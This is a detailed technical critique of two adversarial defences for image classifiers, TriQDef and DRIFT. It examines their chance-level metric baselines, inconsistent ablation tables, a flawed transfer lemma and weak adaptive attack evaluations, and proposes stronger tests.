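The chance level of Edge IoU depends on how many points the threshold marks. If two unrelated maps each mark a share $p$ of the points, they both mark a share $p^2$ and at least one marks $2p-p^2$, so

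$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The value expected by chance is 0.08 when $p$, the share of points marked, is 15%, as it is for the soft threshold. The paper does not give the hard threshold used for the measurements. If that threshold marked 25% of the points, the value expected by chance would be 0.14, and if it marked a third, 0.20.

Even with a 15% threshold, the agreement could arise without matching edges. Suppose both gradients are strong only on the object, which fills half of the image, and their edges fall at random within it. Each map then marks 30% of that half, and the expected IoU is 0.18. The reported values could therefore mean only that networks at different precisions are sensitive to roughly the same part of the image.

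HOG vectors have a much higher chance level because their entries are never negative. The following estimate is unpublished. It assumes that the $n$ points in a cell are independent, that their edge directions are uniform, and that their horizontal and vertical changes follow the same normal distribution. Each point adds its edge strength to one of nine ranges of angle. For two unrelated maps with many cells, the cosine is then approximately

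$$\cos_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{(\mathbb{E}h)^2}{\mathbb{E}h^2} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(h)/(\mathbb{E}h)^2} \approx \frac{1}{1+10.5/n}$$

where $h$ is one entry of a histogram. The number 10.5 is $9\times 4/\pi - 1$, and the factor $4/\pi$ comes from the variation in edge strength. Larger cells average out more of the randomness, so their histograms look more alike. The table also shows two other ways of building the histogram.

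| Histogram | 4 by 4 cells | 8 by 8 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ranges, each point counted in one | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Nine ranges, each point split between the nearest two | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Four ranges, each point counted in one | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The paper does not give the number of angle ranges, so its 0.80 to 0.82 could be well above chance or close to it. Real gradient maps also violate the assumptions. Neighbouring points are correlated, which leaves fewer independent points per cell and lowers the chance level. With only 8 effectively independent points per cell, the first entry in the table would be 0.43. If horizontal and vertical edges were more common than others, the cosine would be higher, even for gradients from different images.

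A better baseline would compare each network's gradient at one image with another network's gradient at a different image. This would keep the correlations and biases of real gradients but remove any agreement specific to the image.

The measurements give some reason to suspect that the HOG cosine has a high chance level. The ordinary cosine is five times as high for the 5-bit and 4-bit pair as for the full and 5-bit pair, but the HOG cosine is only 0.01 higher. A measure that varies so little between pairs can't explain why patches transfer better within some pairs than others.

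HOG cosines vary more when Guesmi and colleagues compute them on activations. In the earliest layer they measured, the cosine on patched images is 0.91 between the 5-bit and 4-bit networks and 0.71 between the full-precision and 5-bit networks, so HOG can detect some real differences. But the cosines are almost the same on clean images, so they may reflect how the networks process any image rather than anything specific to patches.

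### Measured edges and penalised edges

TriQDef's training doesn't penalise exactly what the paper measures. It compares Edge IoU with SoftDice for the activations of the full-precision and 5-bit networks. The last column converts Edge IoU to the Dice score for the same hard maps.

| Layer | Edge IoU | SoftDice | Dice implied by Edge IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| L1 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
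| L2 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The networks agree most in L1 when measured by Edge IoU, but least there when measured by SoftDice. Their SoftDice score of 0.27 is not far above the 0.15 expected from two unrelated hard maps that each mark 15% of the points. A difference in thresholds could explain the reversal. If the hard threshold marked most of the points in L1, the maps would overlap heavily regardless of where their strongest edges were.

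The deepest layer shows a similar pattern. Edge IoU is 1.00 between every pair of quantised networks, so their edge maps appear identical. Yet the HOG cosines for the same layer are between 0.68 and 0.81 on patched images, so the networks could still differ considerably there. A threshold that marks every point would produce an IoU of 1.00 despite such differences. Guesmi and colleagues acknowledge that the hard measures reach their maximum and use soft ones partly for that reason, but they still cite the high values as evidence of shared structure.

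### Same edges, opposite effects

Even genuine agreement in edges and textures need not help an attack transfer. Sobel filters respond only to differences between neighbouring points, so adding the same number everywhere changes neither the edges nor the HOG vector. But to first order, that number may determine whether a patch raises or lowers the loss.

Suppose a fine texture alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. One network's gradient is the texture plus 3, with values of 4 and 2, and another's is the texture minus 3, with values of $-2$ and $-4$. Away from the border, the two gradients have identical edges and HOG vectors, but the cosine between the gradients is $-0.8$. Brightening the region raises the first network's loss and lowers the second's.

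Two gradients can also have a high cosine when their edges agree only by chance. For example, if they have unrelated textures but the same added value of 3, their cosine is 0.9. A network could therefore satisfy TriQDef's gradient penalty and still be easy to attack through a surrogate.

Guesmi and colleagues support the penalty with a formula that makes transfer proportional to the sum of the cosine, the Edge IoU and the HOG cosine. They define this relation rather than derive it. For the two gradients with opposite effects, it gives $-0.8 + 1 + 1 = 1.2$, a high score even though a small brightening would not transfer between them.

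The argument is more plausible for large changes. A patch can make a pixel much brighter or much darker, and either change may disrupt a network that depends on that part of the image. Shared edges could then show where several networks are sensitive, even when their gradients have opposite signs. One could test this by building pairs of networks with similar cosines but different amounts of structural agreement, then comparing how well patches transfer between them. *TriQDef* contains no such comparison.

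The measures also cover much more of the image than the attacker can change. A 6 by 6 patch takes up 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, and to first order only the gradient inside it affects the result. To save computation, the implementation halves the resolution of the maps before computing edges and histograms, so the patch covers only about 3 by 3 points, less than one HOG cell. The penalty can change the mix of edge directions there, but most of its value comes from outside the patch.

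### Results on familiar and unfamiliar patches

TriQDef's reported protection is substantial. The table gives attack success rates on 2-bit networks for patches with sizes, positions or precisions absent from training. PatchAttack searches for patches by querying a network, and the deformable attack also optimises the patch's shape. The main comparison used a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for ImageNet.

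| Attack | CIFAR-10, patch training | CIFAR-10, TriQDef | ImageNet, patch training | ImageNet, TriQDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN | 65.3% | 27.3% | 64.6% | 30.7% |
| GAP | 63.2% | 25.5% | 62.1% | 32.9% |
| PatchAttack | 70.1% | 23.5% | 67.8% | 28.4% |
| Deformable patch | 68.4% | 29.6% | 67.9% | 35.2% |

LAVAN's success rate against the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network was 26.2% with patches like those in training, only 1.1 points lower than with unfamiliar patches. TriQDef also reduced LAVAN's success rate on 2-bit versions of VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-20 and AlexNet from 74–79% to 20–23%.

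But patch-based adversarial training may be a weak baseline. GAP succeeded 47.9% of the time on an undefended 2-bit ResNet-56, while unfamiliar patches were reported to succeed 63.2% of the time after patch training. Training on patches may have made the network worse at resisting other patches, or the tests may have used different patches. The defended results average over several patch sizes and positions, so the figures may not be directly comparable. If they are, TriQDef improves on no defence by 22 points, compared with 38 points over patch training.

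The defence had little effect on clean accuracy. Training times and peak memory in the table are relative to ordinary quantisation-aware training.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, 2-bit | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 89.4% | 78.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, patch training | 88.2% | 75.5% | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, TriQDef | 89.4% | 75.8% | 1.47 | 1.17 |
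| ImageNet, ordinary | 85.2% | 73.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, patch training | 84.1% | 71.8% | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet, TriQDef | 85.2% | 72.5% | 1.60 | 1.23 |

The training times are plausible if the ordinary baseline was also trained at every precision. Each precision needs its own forward and backward passes, so a single-precision baseline should have trained several times faster than TriQDef. The paper describes the baseline as having several quantisers but also lists the extra passes as part of TriQDef's overhead, so it is unclear whether the baseline also ran them.

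### Do the penalties provide the protection?

TriQDef trains on patched images as well as penalising agreement, so its results don't show by themselves that the penalties work. Guesmi and colleagues removed one penalty at a time and measured LAVAN's success rate on the 2-bit networks:

| Training | CIFAR-10, familiar | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar | ImageNet, familiar | ImageNet, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
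| Full TriQDef | 26.2% | 27.3% | 28.5% | 30.7% |
| No gradient penalty | 37.6% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 35.6% |
| No feature penalty | 55.9% | 55.9% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Patch training | 39.7% | 65.3% | 37.1% | 64.6% |

If the reported figures are correct, both penalties matter, and the feature penalty matters more. But without the feature penalty, the results for familiar and unfamiliar patches are identical on both datasets, and they are also identical at 32, 5 and 4 bits, which makes eight exact matches. Two different sets of patches would very rarely match this often, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

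Without the feature penalty, TriQDef should still include patch training and the gradient penalty. Yet LAVAN, one of the familiar patches, succeeded more often against this version than against ordinary patch training, by 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. Either the gradient penalty made the model more vulnerable when used without the feature penalty, or this version lacked some of the patch training.

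Differences between two versions of the paper make the second possibility harder to dismiss. In an August 2025 preprint, Guesmi and colleagues give a total loss with no classification term for patched images and contrast TriQDef with defences that rely on adding patches to training. In the 2026 version, they add that term with full weight and state that half of each batch is patched. They also change the ImageNet patch size from 64 by 64 pixels to 50 by 50. The success rates for LAVAN and GAP are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

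Comparing TriQDef with ordinary patch training can't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the two also differ in their pool of patches, the use of shared weights and the gradual introduction of low precisions. Any of these could help the network with unfamiliar patches. Testing a version of TriQDef that kept these features but dropped both penalties would have been more informative.

The effect of the gradient penalty is also in doubt, because TriQDef's ablation results without it match the QADT-R paper's figures for LAVAN's success rate after removing the random changes to gradients. The table lists the QADT-R figures from low to high precision and the TriQDef figures from high to low.

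| Test | QADT-R without gradient changes: 2, 4, 8, 32 bits | TriQDef without gradient penalty: 32, 5, 4, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 33.2, 31.7, 29.4, 27.6 | 43.2, 41.7, 39.4, 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, unfamiliar | 38.8, 36.9, 33.7, 31.8 | 48.8, 46.9, 43.7, 41.8 |
| ImageNet, familiar | 38.6, 36.8, 34.2, 32.5 | 48.6, 46.8, 44.2, 42.5 |
| ImageNet, unfamiliar | 42.6, 40.8, 37.5, 35.6 | 42.6, 40.8, 37.5, 35.6 |

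In the first three rows, every figure for TriQDef is exactly 10 points higher, and in the last row the figures are equal. Neither paper explains the match. Without an explanation, the rise from 26.2% to 37.6% after removing the gradient penalty is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

QADT-R's ablation is also hard to interpret. At 2 bits, the LAVAN attack succeeds against the full defence 19.3% of the time in the main comparison on CIFAR-10, but 31.3% of the time in the ablation. Removing the gradient changes raised the ablation rate by only 1.9 points, the smallest effect of the defence's three components. Removing the training patches optimised on quantised networks raised it by 8.2 points, so better training patches appear to explain more of QADT-R's protection than inconsistent gradients do.

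Changing the strength of TriQDef's penalties gives another indication of their effect. The table shows accuracy at 2 bits, before and after a LAVAN attack:

| Feature weight | Gradient weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 61.5% | 39.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 73.4% | 40.2% |

Raising both weights lowered accuracy under attack by nearly 14 points. Shifting weight from features to gradients left clean accuracy about the same but made the network much easier to fool. This suggests gradient disagreement is less useful than feature disagreement, or that the network trains poorly under a strong gradient penalty. The paper labels these results CIFAR-10, but the clean accuracies in the first row equal its ImageNet figures at all four precisions, so the rows may come from different datasets.

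One comparison with other defences has a similar labelling problem. For patch training on ImageNet, the main results list attack success rates of 53.4% at 32 bits and 37.1% at 2 bits for a ResNet-34. The comparison lists the same two numbers as robust accuracies for a ResNet-50. The numbers cannot be both for the same test, because an attack that succeeds 53.4% of the time leaves at most 46.6% of images correctly classified. The comparison lists robust accuracies of 78.3% and 65.8% for TriQDef, but its margin over patch training is uncertain until the labels are resolved.

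### Agreement after training

Guesmi and colleagues measure edge and HOG agreement to motivate the penalties, but they don't report it for the trained defence. Readers therefore can't tell whether the penalties reduced agreement, or whether the precisions with the largest reduction gained the most protection. The training code already computes soft versions of these measures, so agreement would be easy to report.

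The full-precision results suggest that TriQDef's protection doesn't come only from disagreement between precisions. LAVAN's success rate on the full-precision ResNet-56 fell from 86.4% without a defence to 32.4% with TriQDef, a larger drop than at 2 bits (73.1% to 26.2%). If the test patches were made on an ordinary full-precision network, that surrogate was not part of TriQDef's training. The penalties compare only the defended network's own precisions, so they could affect its agreement with the surrogate only indirectly. Training on a varied pool of patches is a more direct explanation.

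A fairer test of the penalties would use patches made on one precision of the finished network to attack another. An attacker might be able to do this if a company published the full-precision version and deployed the 2-bit one. The paper lists precision as one way its test patches vary, but it does not specify whether they came from the defended network or from ordinary networks of different precisions.

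### An attacker who has the defended network

*TriQDef* reports no experiment that optimises a patch on the defended network using that network's gradients. The low success rates therefore show resistance to transferred patches, and a white-box attacker might do much better.

PatchAttack doesn't fill this gap. It uses reinforcement learning to choose a patch's content and position from a network's outputs, so it can adapt to a target without gradients. The 2026 paper describes it as an adaptive black-box attack, but according to the preprint, Guesmi and colleagues ran its search on the full-precision model and then transferred the patches to quantised networks. With 9,500 queries and patches covering 6% of the image, its success rate on a 5-bit ResNet-50 was 75.4% without a defence and 25.4% with TriQDef. The preprint labels this an ImageNet result, whereas the 2026 paper gives the same 25.4%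 for CIFAR-10.

Querying the defended network directly would be a stronger test. The paper also describes most of a suitable white-box attack. As an alternative to the fixed pool, it proposes optimising patches during training:

$$P \leftarrow \Pi\left(P + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_P \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_{b_k}(x_{\text{adv}}^{(k)}), y\big)\right)\right)$$

Each of the $K$ samples uses a random position, a small geometric change and a random precision $b_k$. The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi$ keeps pixel values within their valid range. The procedure is EOT applied to patches. Guesmi and colleagues suggest it for ablations and adaptive settings but report no results from it.

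An evaluator could run the same procedure on the finished network, with the same checks as for an attack on an ensemble. If the attacker knows that the product runs at 2 bits, every sample should use that precision, because averaging over other precisions would weaken the attack.

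## Do filters trained for gradient divergence survive adaptive attacks?

Amira Guesmi and Muhammad Shafique, two of the three researchers behind TriQDef, also developed DRIFT (Divergent Response in Filtered Transformations), a defence that trains input filters instead of whole networks. It passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, before an ordinary classifier labels it. Training pushes the input gradients computed through the four filters to point in different directions. *DRIFT* was presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the experimental results come from the September 2025 preprint. Unlike *TriQDef*, the preprint includes attacks that use the finished defence's own gradients.

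### Gradient consensus

Random image transformations are an older kind of defence. BaRT, for example, applies five or ten randomly chosen changes to each image, such as blurring, noise and colour shifts. Attackers usually defeat such defences with EOT, which averages the gradient over many random draws. Guesmi and Shafique attribute this to "gradient consensus", meaning that the gradients through different transformations point in similar directions. For two filters with input gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, they define consensus as the squared cosine:

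$$\Gamma_{ij} = \cos^2(g_i, g_j)$$

An unpublished calculation shows two ways in which low consensus could hinder EOT. Suppose a defence has a very large number of transformations, whose gradients all have length 1 and an average cosine of $r$ with one another. The average of all these gradients has length $\sqrt r$. If the attacker averages $K$ random draws, the cosine between the result and the true average is roughly

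$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1-r}{Kr}}}$$

Five draws give a cosine of 0.91 when $r = 0.5$ but only 0.46 when $r = 0.05$, where it takes about 100 draws to reach 0.92. The shorter average gradient improves robustness, whereas the noisier estimate only makes the attacker do more computation.

BaRT's results fit this explanation. PGD with BPDA and EOT, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, reduced its accuracy to between 5.2% and 11.23% on four ImageNet classifiers. But *DRIFT* reports no gradient cosines for BaRT, so the failure could have another cause, such as perturbations that still work after blurring and added noise.

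### The filters and their training

Each filter adds a small learned correction to the image:

$$f(x) = x + W_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 * x)$$

The first convolution, $W_1$, turns the three colour channels into 16, and $W_2$ turns those 16 back into three. Both use 3 by 3 kernels, so each output pixel depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the image. A filter has fewer than 900 weights, and the classifier behind it keeps its original weights. DRIFT takes 0.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.5 to 17 seconds for DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations.

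With the published weights, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{JS}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{LVJP}} + L_{\text{adv}}$$

- $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss on clean images, averaged over the four filters.
- $L_{\text{JS}}$ penalises filters that respond to the same changes in the image. It averages $\cos^2(J_i^\top v,\, J_j^\top v)$ over pairs of filters, where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of filter $i$'s output and $v$ is a random vector.
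- $L_{\text{LVJP}}$ does the same for each filter combined with the classifier. It adds up the classifier's 1,000 raw scores with random weights $w$ and compares the input gradients of that sum. It also compares each filter with the unfiltered classifier.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the highest loss among the four filters on an image that PGD has altered to fool the unfiltered classifier.

The random vectors make the penalties practical to compute. Backpropagation computes $J_i^\top v$ in one pass, whereas the full matrix for a 224 by 224 colour image would have over 22 billion entries. Training uses five random vectors of each kind at every step.

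The attacked images in $L_{\text{adv}}$ are made by attacking the classifier alone, so this term trains the filters to resist an attacker who doesn't know about them. Only the two separation penalties, $L_{\text{JS}}$ and $L_{\text{LVJP}}$, target an attacker who knows the filters are there.

### What do the random vectors measure?

When $v$ is random, the cosine in $L_{\text{JS}}$ is close to the cosine between the two filters' derivative matrices, flattened into vectors. A filter that leaves the image unchanged has the identity matrix as its derivative. If each filter's derivative is the identity plus an unrelated matrix $a$ times as large, the cosine between them is $1/(1+a^2)$, which is 0.92 at $a = 0.3$ and falls to 0.1 only at $a = 3$. A low cosine therefore requires filters that are far from the identity, but Guesmi and Shafique say the design keeps them close to it.

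Both could be true if the filters mainly change how the system responds to fine detail. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so two filters can treat pixel-level noise very differently while hardly altering a clean photograph. A random vector consists mostly of such noise. Training could then make the filters respond differently to fine perturbations but similarly to coarse ones. This is conjecture, but an evaluator could check it by restricting the attack to smooth perturbations.

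The penalty on the raw scores could also miss shared weaknesses. Suppose two filters give identical gradients for the correct class's score and perpendicular gradients for the other 999 classes' scores, all of the same length. A random weighting of the scores then gives an average cosine of only 0.001, even though a perturbation that lowers the correct class's score through one filter lowers it equally through the other. Measuring the cosine between the trained filters' loss gradients would show whether this happens, but *DRIFT* does not report it.

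### A bound with the wrong power of the cosine

*DRIFT* supports its penalties with a lemma about a perturbation made with filter $i$'s gradient. It states that the probability of the perturbation succeeding through filter $j$ is at most

$$p_j \le C\,\varepsilon\,G\,\Gamma_{ij}$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient length and $C$ is a constant that depends on the smoothness of the loss and the image's margin. But the first-order gain from a transferred step is proportional to the cosine, not to its square. At a cosine of 0.1, the attacker gets 10% of the white-box gain, while $\Gamma$ is only 0.01. The proof sketch moves from one to the other by "squaring the cosine similarity" and gives no reason why that is allowed.

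A linear example shows that the lemma is false as stated. If two linear models have score gradients of length 1 and each gives an image a score of 1, a step along one model's gradient fools the other once its length exceeds $1/\cos\theta$. The required length is 10 at a cosine of 0.1 and 100 at a cosine of 0.01, where the lemma's bounds are $0.1C$ and $0.01C$. Since the attack succeeds in both cases, $C$ would have to be at least 10 in the first and at least 100 in the second, and no constant is large enough for every angle. If the lemma used the cosine instead of its square, the bound would be $C$ in both cases and the contradiction would disappear.

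The lemma also fails for orthogonal gradients, where it implies that no attack transfers. It limits the perturbation's L-infinity norm, and an FGSM step within that limit can transfer between models with orthogonal gradients. Curvature can also allow transfer between such models. A corrected bound would need one term for the L-infinity limit and another for curvature, and its main term would shrink more slowly as the gradients diverge.

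Even with a corrected lemma, the theorem would not apply to an attacker who knows the defence, because it covers a perturbation made on a single filter and tested on the others, whereas an adaptive attacker uses all four. In the earlier calculation for linear models, fooling four members with orthogonal gradients took only twice the perturbation needed to fool one. Liu and colleagues needed an average change of about 1.25 on the 0 to 255 scale to fool ordinary ImageNet networks, and a budget of 4/255 allows a change of 4 at every pixel value. If each filtered classifier is about as easy to fool as those networks, the budget should be large enough to fool all four at once.

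### ImageNet results

Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The table gives accuracy under attacks with a budget of 4/255 and 40 steps.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD on the unfiltered classifier | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT | PGD with BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 76.19% | 53.78% | 50.12% | 60.19% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 76.83% | 50.40% | 49.66% | 53.68% |
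| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 76.67% | 48.15% | 47.97% | 57.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 74.66% | 56.74% | 54.90% | 64.17% |

Adding BPDA made the attack weaker, because DRIFT's filters are differentiable and replacing them with the identity only discards information. The paper's discussion highlights the 60.19% accuracy for ResNet-v2, but a stronger attack in the same table reduced accuracy to 50.12%.

The ablation gives accuracy under adaptive PGD for filters trained with different combinations of the separation penalties. All four versions include $L_{\text{CE}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$.

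| Separation penalties | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 2.65% | 9.52% | 8.47% |
| $L_{\text{JS}}$ only | 39.80% | 38.54% | 36.71% | 40.12% |
| $L_{\text{LVJP}}$ only | 47.61% | 45.11% | 40.87% | 49.73% |
| Both | 53.78% | 50.40% | 48.15% | 56.74% |

When the attacker ignored the filters, every version kept between 74% and 80% accuracy. Resistance to that attack therefore comes from training on images of the same kind, and the separation penalties matter only when the attacker uses the filters' gradients. The rise from 3.70% to 53.78% is the best evidence for DRIFT, if the attack was strong enough.

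### Five draws from four filters

With only four filters, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly with one pass through each, without EOT. The attack described in *DRIFT* instead draws a filter at random five times per step, which takes more computation and gives a less accurate estimate. Five draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

The error is largest when the defence works as intended. If the four gradients are identical, a single draw gives the exact average. If they are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the estimate from $K$ draws and the true average is about $1/\sqrt{1+3/K}$, which is 0.79 for five draws, 0.88 for ten and 0.93 for twenty. The separation penalties therefore make the test attack less accurate, and the ablation counts any resulting failures as robustness.

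Guesmi and Shafique also varied the number of draws for ViT-B/16:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, increasing the number of draws from five to twenty lowered accuracy by 19 points, to 38.57%, but the main results for all four classifiers appear to use five. Filters trained without separation penalties reached only 8.47%, so sampling error does not explain the whole gain on ViT-B/16. However, accuracy was still falling between ten and twenty draws, and the exact average might lower it further.

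### Attacking one filter at a time

Another experiment in *DRIFT* suggests that the adaptive attack was too weak on the other classifiers as well. The attacker ran PGD on one filter and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other three. The paper presents the fairly high accuracy of those three as evidence that the gradients diverged, but it does not report the accuracy of the attacked filter.

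These figures allow an estimate of the whole defence's accuracy. If the attack always fools the filter it was made on, the expected accuracy with a randomly chosen filter is the sum of the other three accuracies divided by four. The table gives this unpublished estimate for the attack that lowers accuracy most.

| Classifier | Accuracy of the filters not attacked | Estimate for the whole defence | Reported for PGD with EOT |
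|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 58–66% | 43.9% | 53.78% |
| Inception-v3 | 43–64% | 37.4% | 50.40% |
| DeiT-S | 44–67% | 41.3% | 48.15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71–77% | 53.9% | 56.74% |

In every row, attacking only one of the four filters would do more damage than the attack meant to account for all four. The reported figures could be correct only if each attacked filter kept at least 39% accuracy for ResNet-v2 and 52% for Inception-v3. That seems unlikely for an ordinary classifier behind a filter with 900 weights, given that the filters trained without separation penalties kept only 3 to 10% under adaptive PGD. An attacker could do even more damage by picking the most damaging filter for each image, or by resubmitting an image until the defence draws a vulnerable filter.

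The transfer figures also show that the filters share many weaknesses. On Inception-v3, clean accuracy is 80.96%, but attacks made on one filter reduced another's accuracy to as little as 42.50%. The filters diverged much more completely on ViT-B/16, where no attack on one filter reduced another's accuracy below 70.95%.

On ResNet-v2, an attack that ignored the filters also did about as well as one that used them. VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack that steadies its gradient by sampling nearby points, was run on the unfiltered classifier and left accuracy at 53.44%, compared with 53.78% for adaptive PGD. This is another sign that adaptive PGD was following poor gradients or needed a better optimiser.

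### How many test images?

*DRIFT* does not state how many images it tested, but its results for JPEG compression on ResNet-v2 probably come from only 189. It says it trained the filters on a random part of ImageNet's validation set and used the rest for evaluation, which could mean tens of thousands of images. However, all 18 percentages for JPEG compression on ResNet-v2 are whole multiples of 1/189, rounded to two decimal places. The clean accuracy of 62.96%, for example, is 119/189. A given percentage would match by chance only about one time in 50.

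With 189 images, a result near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. The effect of adding both separation penalties is far too large to be chance. The difference between 47.61% and 53.78% on ResNet-v2 is about 12 images and is much less certain, though testing both versions on the same images would make the comparison more precise. Some of the adaptive results, including 53.78%, are not multiples of 1/189, so they may be averages over several runs or come from a different number of images.

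Some of the baseline results are impossible or implausible. With the stronger JPEG compression, ResNet-v2 had 44.97% accuracy on clean images, 62.43% under an L2 version of PGD and 65.61% under FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. An attacker who can leave an image unchanged should never raise accuracy, so either the clean figure is wrong or the attacked images were processed differently. For an adversarially trained Inception-v3, accuracy was 7.3% under AutoAttack but only 2.4% under plain PGD, even though AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD. These errors don't directly affect DRIFT's own figures, but they make its margin over other defences hard to trust.

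Guesmi and Shafique also compare DRIFT with randomised smoothing under L2 budgets. On ResNet-50 at an L2 distance of 1, DRIFT had 55.34% accuracy under attack and the smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 45%. They warn that the two numbers aren't equivalent. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the comparison can't show which model is more robust.

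### Checks for gradient masking

Several findings suggest that DRIFT does not rely on the crudest forms of gradient masking. It has no non-differentiable steps such as rounding, and more accurate gradient estimates made the attack stronger, as expected. Accuracy also fell steeply as the attack budget grew. On ViT-B/16, the input gradients had a median length of 1.67, and 90% of them were between 0.44 and 5.72, so they neither vanished nor exploded.

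Guesmi and Shafique also tested how accurately the gradients describe local changes in the loss. They moved each image a short distance forwards and backwards along ten random unit vectors and compared the measured slope of the loss with the slope calculated from the gradient. The median error was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they take as a sign that the gradients are informative.

The error looks small only because the slopes are small too. In a space of 150,528 pixel values, a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.004, along a random direction. The typical error was therefore at least as large as the slope itself, and predicting zero for every slope could have done about as well. One likely reason is that the test used BPDA, so it computed the gradient as if the filters were not there. The test would be far more sensitive if it used exact derivatives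 and measured slopes along the gradient instead of random directions.

They also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth, almost flat surface. The plot covers moves of up to 3/255, or 0.012, along each of two random directions of length 1. An attack that changes every pixel value by 4/255 moves the image by an L2 distance of about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far. Spread over the whole image, the plotted move changes a typical pixel value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. Nearly any differentiable network would look flat at that scale, so the plot can't show whether the loss has spikes like those that trapped attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

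### A stronger attack on DRIFT

Other researchers do not appear to have published a re-evaluation of DRIFT. One would take little computation, because the four filters are small. An evaluator could run PGD on the exact average loss, using the filters' true derivatives and several random starts, and also attack each filter separately. Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC attack could find perturbations that PGD on the average loss misses. Scoring each image by the perturbation that succeeds through the most filters would give a fairer figure than any of these attacks alone.

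The evaluator should run the same attacks on filters trained without separation penalties. Guesmi and Shafique recommend three to five filters but give no accuracy figures for other numbers, so repeating the tests with one, two and eight would also help. If the filters' gradients are nearly orthogonal and the linear calculation holds, the size of the perturbation needed to fool them all should grow with the square root of their number.
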